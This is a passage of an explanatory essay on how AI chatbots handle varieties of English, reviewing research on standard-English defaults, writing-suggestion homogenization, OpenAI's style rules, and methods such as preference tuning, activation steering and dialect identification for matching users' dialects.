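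The best reply to the argument is that a shared convention doesn't have to rank people. Drivers keep left in Japan and right in Germany, and nobody takes either rule as an insult. A chatbot has to write in some variety, and standard English may just be the one most readers know. But people treat standard English as a sign of education and intelligence, not merely as a convention, which weakens this reply.

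How much a chatbot adds to that prestige probably depends on how it treats the user's own words. Answering "This jacket machine washable?" in standard English does not judge the question, but saying that it contains a grammatical error does. The objection is therefore much stronger against corrections and rewrites than against ordinary replies. A company could partly meet it by having its chatbot offer "a standard English version" instead of "a corrected version".

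In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) finds the same ranking of varieties in how companies train models and in how people talk about AI. The workers who judge models' answers during post-training are typically told to favor correctness and consistency. Many of them live in Africa and Asia, and they may be enforcing a standard by which their own English is wrong.

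His main example from public debate is the word "delve". In April 2024 the American investor Paul Graham wrote on Twitter that he had received an email containing the word, which he called a sign that ChatGPT had written the email. The post got more than 17 million views. Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before ChatGPT. Some pointed out that teachers abroad already suspected foreign students of cheating and would now have another reason to do so.

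Alex Hern, a journalist at The Guardian, suggested that ChatGPT had picked up "delve" from African workers who helped train it, since the word was much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. Ugwuanyi rejects this explanation. In a large collection of online news, he found "delve into" most often in countries and territories such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and less often in Nigeria and Ghana. But Hern was writing about business English and compared Nigeria only with England and the United States, so this finding doesn't refute him.

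Wherever ChatGPT got the word, a Nigerian who writes formal English as their school taught it can now lose credibility for sounding like a chatbot. Complaints about American English don't cover this harm.

### Whether people's own writing drifts

In the same news collection, "delve into" appeared between 1.47 and 1.69 times per million words from 2018 to 2022, then 4.68 times in 2023, as ChatGPT spread. Chatbots may be changing how people write, but they may also have written or edited some of those articles, so the rise doesn't prove that anyone's own vocabulary changed.

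The randomized experiment in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* offers better evidence. Its 60 Indian and 58 American participants wrote about a favorite food, a public figure and a holiday, and drafted an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Each text had to be at least 50 words long. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing a key. The suggestions made up an average of 53 percent of the finished text for these Indian participants and 42 percent for the Americans.

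The researchers then used an embedding model to measure how similar the Indian and American texts were. They also trained a simple program to tell which country a writer came from.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American texts (1 = identical) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Writer's country identified correctly, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
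| Writer's country identified correctly, emails only | 82.9% | 60% |

The email result is the most striking, because that task didn't ask about food or festivals that might reveal the writer's background. But the program did only slightly better than labeling every email Indian, which would have been right for 36 of the 65 people who had suggestions, or 55 percent.

Texts also became more alike within each country, which suggests that everyone moved toward GPT-4o's style and that not all of the change was a move toward American writing. To find the direction of the change, the researchers compared people who had suggestions with people from the other country who did not. Suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to unaided Indian writing by 0.12. The larger shift was toward American writing, but both effects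 are small. The significance tests also treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent when only 118 people had written them, so the results are less certain than they look.

The researchers didn't count dialect features. A grammar checker found no significant drop in errors in the Indian texts, so corrected grammar alone doesn't explain the change. Some of the change was in content. GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi first as a favorite food. Three Indian writers who had suggestions chose sushi, and none of those without suggestions did.

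The experiment also measured only what people wrote while the suggestions were on, not whether they wrote differently afterward. Reading a chatbot's replies probably influences people's writing less than accepting suggested phrases does.

Whether this drift would be unfair is a separate question. The suggestions cut Indian participants' writing time by 35 percent, and participants were free to ignore them, although the Indians accepted more suggestions than the Americans for a similar gain. Someone writing to an employer may reasonably want to sound like everyone else. But while each writer saves time, the loss of a local style affects the whole community, so free choices could lead to a result that few people would have chosen.

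But some of the usages that would disappear were imposed. Nayeem and Rafiei note that colonial expansion brought British conventions into schools, government and law in countries such as India and Nigeria. Replacing "colour" with "color" there swaps one imported standard for another, which is a smaller loss than losing a local coinage such as "prepone".

Ugwuanyi describes how AI may make English both more uniform and more varied, which the linguist Christian Mair calls the "standardisation paradox". Models favor standard forms, but they are also trained on text by English speakers all over the world. Ugwuanyi thinks it is unclear how far the trend toward variety can go.

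### The case for writing standard English to everyone

Standard English is practical because people generally learn to read it at school, whatever they speak at home, and users often forward a chatbot's text to a colleague or a landlord. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that supporters of standard languages have long cited mutual understanding, easier administration and access to education. They answer that these benefits have never been evenly shared, and that AI could in principle support many varieties without making everyone converge on one. A chatbot writes a new text for each user, so it doesn't have to settle on one variety as a newspaper does. This makes their answer strong when only the user will read the text, but it is weak when the text will be forwarded to other people.

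Many users also expect standard English from a computer, if only out of habit, so a chatbot that suddenly switched to dialect could startle the people it was meant to please.

A chatbot that matches a user's dialect also has to guess what that dialect is. A missing "a" or "the" may come from a speaker of Indian English, a learner of English or somebody in a hurry. Even a fairly accurate detector would often be wrong when it flags a variety that few users write. Suppose that 500 of a chatbot's 10,000 users write AAE, and that a detector recognizes 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag 450 people who write AAE and 475 who don't, so more than half of the AAE replies would go to the wrong people.

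A chatbot can avoid some of these mistakes by following the user's wording without guessing at the user's background. If a message contains "colour", the reply can use British spelling wherever the user is. This also works for some vocabulary, but it works badly for grammar, because a model can't just copy the user's grammar and has to infer which dialect they are writing. Imitating a dialect's grammar also risks stereotyping it.

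Some critics object to chatbots imitating AAE even if the imitation is flawless. Smith and colleagues cite scholars who describe white speakers' use of AAE as "linguistic minstrelsy", after the stage shows in which white performers caricatured Black people. They worry that technology companies will profit from a community's language while giving it no credit, payment or control. One of their examples is a "Gen Z Translator" built on ChatGPT, which often produces AAE but presents it as young people's slang. Another is Russian misinformation bots posing as Black people online.

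In both examples, outsiders use AAE for their own purposes, and no chatbot is answering someone who writes it. Outsiders could still do this if chatbots always replied to AAE speakers in standard English. To prevent it, a company would have to stop its models from writing AAE at all, which Smith and colleagues consider a form of erasure. A narrower objection applies to answering AAE speakers in AAE, because the company behind the chatbot is usually an outsider too. Replying in standard English avoids having an outsider perform the dialect, but it doesn't compensate anyone for the AAE already in the training data.

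Smith and colleagues would prefer communities to control how companies use their language. They point to Te Hiku Media, a Māori-owned nonprofit in New Zealand that collected more than 300 hours of recordings from Māori speakers and built its own speech tools. This approach would be harder to copy for AAE because no single organization can consent on behalf of everyone who speaks it.

### Letting users choose

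Smith and colleagues conclude that no single behavior is correct for every chatbot and every user. Companies could compromise by letting each person choose, but people who never open the settings will keep the default.

The default also determines who has to make an effort. If a chatbot starts in standard American English, a Nigerian who wants Nigerian English must find the right setting or repeat the request in each new conversation. If it matches the user's dialect by default, a Nigerian who writes in Nigerian English but wants standard English replies must turn matching off. An American who writes standard English doesn't have to do anything under either default. No default removes this inequality, but a setting that is easy to find and carries over to later conversations would make it small.

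The default should depend on how much an unwanted reply bothers people, as well as on how many people want each option. A caricature of a user's dialect can insult them, while an unwanted reply in standard English is usually a minor annoyance. As long as models often imitate dialects badly, this favors starting with standard grammar and making it easy to choose dialect instead. Spelling is different because few people would take offense at getting back the spelling they used, so there is little reason to answer "colour" with "color".

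A menu would also need names for the options. National labels such as "English (India)" leave out varieties that don't belong to a country. An option called "African American English" would fill one gap, but choosing it would reveal the user's likely race to the company. An option called "Write the way I write" would avoid that label, but it resembles the instruction that made ChatGPT's replies more stereotyped in Fleisig and colleagues' study.

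The products reflect the American default. Nayeem and Rafiei report that ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both offer "English (US)" as a primary English setting. This setting may change only the menus and buttons, in which case users still have to ask for the English they want in replies.

Asking a chatbot for another variety of English doesn't always work. The models that Nayeem and Rafiei tested often kept to American wording when asked for British English. Ugwuanyi describes an experiment in which the linguist Maria Kuteeva asked ChatGPT-4 to reproduce an academic abstract in Nigerian English. The result exaggerated the variety's features and drew heavily on Nigerian Pidgin. A Nigerian academic who made the same request would have to correct the text, which is extra work that a colleague content with American English would avoid.

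### What OpenAI says it wants

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, called for "correct spelling, grammar, and punctuation". The rule didn't specify whose spelling or grammar counted as correct. It was a guideline, OpenAI's term for an instruction that context can override without an explicit request from the user.

In OpenAI's examples, models could match a user's tone. The approved answer to "yooooooooo" was "Yo! What's up?", and a user who excitedly announced their admission to law school got "Yessss congrats!" Both answers match the users' informality, but neither uses the grammar of a nonstandard dialect.

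The rules for spoken replies were stricter. Models were to speak in any accent on request, without exaggerating it, but not to change accents otherwise. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model asked about Mount Everest should not switch to a Nepalese accent. In another, a user on video wears traditional clothing and asks for dinner recipes. OpenAI called it presumptuous to suggest dishes from the culture the clothing seemed to indicate.

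OpenAI's rules for tone and accent could each apply to written dialect. Under the tone rule, a message in African American English (AAE) could be enough to justify a reply in AAE, while under the accent rule the user would have to ask first. The accent rule fits grammar better, because inferring a dialect from a few features comes close to guessing someone's background from their clothes. The tone rule fits spelling better, because the user has already shown which spelling they use.

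OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes how the company adapts its products to different countries. OpenAI wants AI to speak "in local languages and with local accents", and it allows local versions to change language or tone but not the substance of the facts. The document doesn't mention matching the dialect a user writes in.

The rules from 2025 may no longer apply in the same form. OpenAI announced a new version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision drops much of the detailed style guidance and adds a section on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in practice.

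A chatbot that paid more attention to context could reply in either AAE or standard English. A message in AAE might mean that the user wants AAE back, or it might only show how that person writes. Since many AAE speakers prefer standard English from a chatbot, the message alone is weak evidence that the user wants AAE. An explicit request, such as "use British spelling", is much clearer, and remembering it would save the user from asking again.

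## Attempts to make models answer in the user's dialect

The simplest way to get a chatbot to write in another dialect is to ask it to. Researchers have also retrained models, adjusted their internal calculations and translated users' questions. Each attempt helps explain why models default to standard American English. For example, if a short instruction produces dialect, the model could already write it, so something other than inability caused the default.

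### What a prompt can change

Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, two instructions that did not tell it to write in a particular dialect. The table shows the convergence ratio under each instruction, where 1 is a full match.

| Instruction | British spelling | African American English (AAE) | Singlish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.058 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Match the user's style and register | 0.104 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
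| Be an assistant from the user's community | 0.136 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

Both instructions increased British spelling but barely affected AAE or Singlish. Naming the dialect and telling the model to reply in it worked far better, both for OLMo-2-7B and for other models. With that instruction, the replies of three small open models contained AAE features at 41 to 59 percent of the rate in genuine AAE text, and Singlish features at 25 to 39 percent of the rate in genuine Singlish text. Without it, no model exceeded 2 percent for either variety. So these models can produce a fair amount of dialect, but they need to be told which one. Feature counts don't measure quality, though, and GPT-4's replies became more stereotyped when Fleisig and colleagues told it to match the writer.

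*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* also tested prompting on its multiple-choice task, where a model picks an AAE or a standard ending for a tweet. One prompt described the two dialects as equivalent and told the model to judge only the meaning. With this prompt, the six models picked the AAE ending 2 to 6 percentage points more often after AAE openings. A model that judged only meaning would have no reason to match the dialect, so the small effect is unsurprising. Four worked examples, each with the matching ending marked as correct, raised the rate by 5 to 10 points.

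### Training a model on how much dialect to use

Kou and colleagues also tried to change the default by adding pairs of replies to a model's preference tuning data. In each pair, the preferred reply was an AAE or Singlish version of the rejected reply, which was in standard English. They first tried this on OLMo-2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, and it worked only when the added pairs made up a third of the data.

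These one-sided pairs had erratic effects. In one of four training runs, the model's replies to Singlish users contained the trained features more than nine times as often as the users' own writing did. The model also used dialect in replies to people who had written in standard English. The pairs included no examples of dialect being excessive or unwanted.

The researchers therefore built "calibrated accommodation pairs", where "calibrated" means that the amount of dialect in a reply should follow the amount in the user's message, with none for someone who writes standard English. They took the model's own reply to the standard version of a request and rewrote it in two ways. The matched version uses dialect features at a rate as close as possible to the user's, and never more than 1.25 times that rate. The heavy version uses them in every sentence.

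Suppose the standard reply is "Your sister isn't going to be upset. The library isn't expensive." For a user who used only a little AAE, the matched version might change only the first "isn't" to "ain't", while the heavy version would change both.

| User's English | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Share of the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE or Singlish | Matched | Standard | Half |
| AAE or Singlish | Matched | Heavy | A quarter |
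| Standard | Standard | Heavy | A quarter |

The researchers mixed 60,000 of these pairs with 120,000 ordinary ones. The pairs contained only some features of AAE and Singlish, so they could test for features the model had not practiced. They also tested Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English, which were not in the pairs. The table shows averages over three or four training runs, tested on 300 new requests.

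| Measure | Ordinary pairs only | One-sided pairs | Calibrated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence on unpracticed features | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.176 |
| Convergence on unpracticed varieties | 0.005 | 0.037 | 0.155 |
| Singlish features, as a multiple of the user's rate | 0.00 | 2.59 | 0.79 |
| AAE features, as a multiple of the user's rate | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Dialect features per 100 words for standard English users | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
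| Dialect features per 100 words after a request for standard English | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

After training on calibrated pairs, the model matched dialect features and varieties it had not been trained to match, without using dialect with users who wrote standard English. A ratio of 0.176 is far from a full match, but about as high as the ratios for British spelling in several commercial chatbots. The model's scores on an instruction-following test did not fall.

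The comparison with one-sided pairs overstates the advantage of calibrated pairs, because Kou and colleagues had built the one-sided pairs with an older program that had a formatting problem. When they rebuilt them with the newer program, convergence on unpracticed features rose by 0.201, slightly more than with calibrated pairs. But the replies to Singlish users then had more than ten times the users' rate of dialect features, so the main advantage of calibrated pairs is that they keep the model from overusing those features.

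Even so, the method met only two of the five criteria the researchers had set in advance. It passed on convergence and following instructions but failed on calibration itself. Replies to AAE users used dialect features at only 17 percent of the users' rate, no closer a match than one-sided pairs had produced. The training data partly explains this, since only 39 percent of the matched replies came within a quarter of the user's rate. Many replies had too few places where the features could occur.

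The method also failed a test of whether replies contain more dialect when the user's message does. This failure matters less, because passing required a larger increase than one-sided pairs produced, and those pairs produced a large increase only by overshooting.

The last failure matters more to users. The model still used some dialect when told "Please answer in Standard English", although the version trained only on ordinary pairs did not. Many AAE speakers prefer standard English from a chatbot, so a model that answers in their dialect by default has to stop when they ask.

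Kou and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the pairs that reject heavy dialect for dialect users, convergence rose by 0.583 instead of 0.173, but the model used more than seven dialect features per 100 words after a request for standard English. Without the pairs for standard English users, nearly all the convergence disappeared. Perhaps the model needs examples from both kinds of user to learn that the reply should depend on the message. Training it only to copy the matched replies, without rejected alternatives, did not raise convergence and made the model worse at following instructions.

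These results come from a very small model. On Qwen3-8B, which has eight times as many parameters, calibrated pairs raised convergence by 0.017, below the researchers' minimum of 0.02, while one-sided pairs raised it by 0.154. The method may need adjusting for each model.

It also remains unclear whether the models caricature the dialects. An expert panel found no exaggeration in 40 of Qwen3-8B's replies, half from each kind of training, but the researchers recruited no outside speakers of the dialects. The researchers also used automatic rules to produce the dialect text, so a model could learn to match a version of AAE that AAE speakers would find odd.

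### Steering a model toward AAE as it writes

Activation steering changes a model's behavior without retraining it. After each of its layers, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. If the hidden states for African American English (AAE) and standard English differ in a consistent way, adding that difference to the hidden states while the model is running should push its output toward AAE.

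*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tried this on the same six models it audited. The study gave each model 7,000 pairs of openings, one in AAE and one in standard English, and recorded the hidden states at the last token. For each layer, it subtracted the standard opening's hidden state from the AAE opening's and averaged the differences across all pairs. Averaging mostly cancels out what is particular to one tweet and keeps what the AAE openings have in common. The study then scaled the average to a length of 1 and called it the dialect direction. If hidden states had only two numbers, an average difference of (3, 4) would have a length of 5, and the direction would be (0.6, 0.8).

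Next, they looked for the layers that mattered most. Using 1,200 tweets, they added random noise to the model's representation of AAE words and phrases, making those words and phrases harder for the model to use. They then restored the original hidden state in one layer at a time and measured how far the model moved back toward the AAE ending. They kept the four layers where this helped most.

While the model runs, the program changes every hidden state in those four layers:

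new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × layer weight × dialect direction

The four weights add up to 1, and the layers that mattered more get larger weights. In the two-number example, with a strength of 0.8 and a weight of 0.25, the program would add 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8), or (0.12, 0.16).

The table shows how often each model picked the AAE ending after an AAE opening, in 2,000 test pairs. The fine-tuned versions had extra training on endings that matched the opening's dialect.

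| Model | Unchanged | Four examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 43.8% | 51.6% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.9% | 48.4% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3-Medium-14B | 32.6% | 42.5% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 29.5% | 36.3% | 41.6% | 50.1% |

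Steering raised the figure by 18 to 24 points, and fine-tuning raised it by 6 to 12. For three of the models, four examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning. But steered models still picked the standard ending a third to half of the time. AAE endings also remained much harder to predict, with perplexity 2.2 to 4.7 times that of standard endings after standard openings.

After standard openings, the models picked the standard ending almost as often as they had before steering, with differences of no more than 3 percentage points. This is a little surprising, because the program adds the same push toward AAE whatever the opening. Steering raised the perplexity of standard text by less than 5 percent in five models, but by 19 percent in Phi-3. Too much steering does more damage. At the highest strength tested, Phi-4 picked the standard ending after a standard opening 68 percent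 of the time, down from 89 percent.

The choice of layers mattered, but less than the method's design might suggest. Steering four random layers reduced the models' log-probability preference for standard English about 30 to 70 percent as much as steering the selected layers did. The preference therefore doesn't seem to be confined to a few layers that a developer could switch off.

The three native AAE speakers rated each of the unmodified models' free continuations beside a steered version, without knowing which was which. All three were on the research team, so outside raters would make a stronger test.

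| Judgment | Steered | Unchanged | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better match for the writer's dialect | 73.0% | 9.8% | 17.2% |
| Follows more naturally | 63.3% | 10.6% | 26.1% |
| Exaggerated, forced or stereotyped | 5.1% | 35.2% | – |

The drop in exaggeration is the most encouraging result, because Fleisig and colleagues found that prompting models to imitate dialect increased it. The difference may be because the dialect direction comes from thousands of real tweets, while a model asked for dialect may reproduce caricatures from its training text.

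In both tests, however, the model continued a tweet in its writer's voice, and nobody rated steered replies to a user. A company would also need to decide when to turn steering on. The method requires access to a model's hidden states, which ordinary users of commercial chatbots don't have.

### Recognizing the user's dialect

A person or program must know which dialect the user writes before naming it in a prompt or choosing a steering direction. Oh and colleagues tested this with DialectLLM, a system that produces the same conversations in nine national varieties of English: American, Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish. It generates conversations in standard American English around words that differ between countries, such as "parking lot", and converts them into the other varieties using rules that native speakers have checked.

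The checking was necessary because native speakers found that text made directly from the rules in the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English sounded exaggerated and often dated. An earlier system based on the atlas wrote "Thou have any tips" for an Irish user, which Irish reviewers called archaic. The atlas also has a single entry for plural forms of "you", so a program may write "y'all" where the local form is "youse". In side-by-side comparisons, native speakers of six of the varieties preferred DialectLLM's version to the earlier system's about 99 percent of the time. Kou and colleagues took many of their grammar rules from the same atlas but used only selected features.

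When 17 models were asked to name the variety of English in a conversation, none identified more than 40 percent of the Canadian conversations correctly on average. Qwen3-235B identified 15 percent correctly and labeled 69 percent American. On the conversations with the most dialect grammar, every model with fewer than eight billion parameters scored below a program that always answered "British". Such a program does fairly well on short conversations because many of them contain nothing that rules out British English.

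A model can't reliably match a dialect it misidentifies, however well it writes. Suppose a chatbot identifies the dialect correctly for 70 percent of its users and then writes a suitable reply in the chosen dialect 80 percent of the time. Only 56 percent of users (0.7 × 0.8) get a suitable reply in their own dialect. Most of the others get a poor imitation of it or a reply in the wrong dialect.

Some errors in identifying a user's dialect matter more than others. A model that mistakes a Canadian user for an American will use the wrong spelling, whereas mistaking a Scottish user for English doesn't affect spelling. Models can also make errors after the variety has been correctly identified. When Oh and colleagues told models which variety to write, some used "aubergine" instead of "eggplant" for Australians, or used British spelling for Philippine English, which follows American spelling.

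Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to pick the reply that suited the user's variety, which raised its accuracy on the shortest conversations from about 30 to 90 percent. The training also made it 16 to 20 points better at naming the variety. Training it to name varieties made it about 11 points worse at picking replies. A developer who wants a model to match the user's variety should therefore train it on replies instead of adding a separate dialect detector.

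The training and test conversations came from the same system, which probably inflates the gains. Picking a ready-made reply is also easier than writing one. On real texts chosen because they contained dialect markers, additional training raised the model's accuracy at identifying the variety from 38.9 to 58.3 percent.

### Translating the question into standard English

Another approach is to remove the dialect before the model answers. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems* (Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues, 2025) applies this to questions about how apps and websites use personal data. One model plays two roles, a dialect expert and a privacy expert. The dialect expert reads a short description of the user's dialect and translates the question into standard American English. The privacy expert answers the translated question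 from a passage of the privacy policy. The dialect expert then compares the answer with the original question and can send it back for revision up to twice.

The researchers used Multi-VALUE, the rule-based program, to convert two sets of standard questions into other dialects. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's F1 scores on one set, in which the model had to decide whether a sentence from the policy answered the question. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed and wrong answers. The five dialects are rural AAE, Jamaican English, Aboriginal English, Welsh English and the English of southwest England.

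| Method | Standard American | Average of five dialects | Largest gap between any two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.394 | 0.324 | 0.093 |
| Question with worked examples | 0.605 | 0.557 | 0.058 |
| Translation and checking | 0.601 | 0.584 | 0.025 |
| Translation and checking with worked examples | 0.611 | 0.596 | 0.019 |

Translation and checking raised the average score for the five dialects by 0.26 compared with asking the question alone. But the score for standard English, which needs no translation, rose by 0.21, so most of the improvement must come from something other than translation, such as the privacy expert's instructions or the second look at each answer. The two rows with worked examples give a fairer test. In those rows, the method added 0.039 for the five dialects and only 0.006 for standard English, so it helped dialect users in particular, but modestly.

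The checking step also introduced errors. Without worked examples, the dialect expert overruled the first answer in 23 percent of cases. It corrected a mistake in 63 percent of those cases and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 24 percent. That is about 146 corrections and 55 new mistakes per 1,000 questions.

Unlike matching, this method hardly depends on identifying the dialect. When Klisura and colleagues removed both the description and the dialect's name, the final score fell only from 0.597 to 0.589. A translator mainly has to work out what the user means, and can often do that without knowing where the user comes from.

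Real dialect would be a harder test, because the translator here mostly had to undo Multi-VALUE's fixed rules. Lin and colleagues found that when AAE speakers had worded the problems themselves, restating each problem first did not raise scores to the standard English level.

Translating first helps a model understand the user, but it doesn't help the model reply in the user's dialect, because the privacy expert never receives the user's wording and the dialect expert checks only whether the answer fits the question. Klisura and colleagues acknowledge that translation may reinforce dominant norms at the expense of dialect. That drawback seems minor for someone who only wants to know whether an app sells their data, and would have got the answer in standard English anyway, but it would matter more to someone who wanted a reply in their own dialect.

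Calibrated pairs and steering are meant to fix poor dialect matching, and there is little evidence that they improve understanding of dialect. Steering made the models label the sentiment of AAE and standard versions of a tweet more consistently, but consistent labels can still be wrong. Both research teams checked that their models could still solve math problems in standard English, but neither reported accuracy on the same problems in dialect. A steered chatbot could therefore reply to a shopper in natural AAE but still misunderstand the request and list the wrong jackets.
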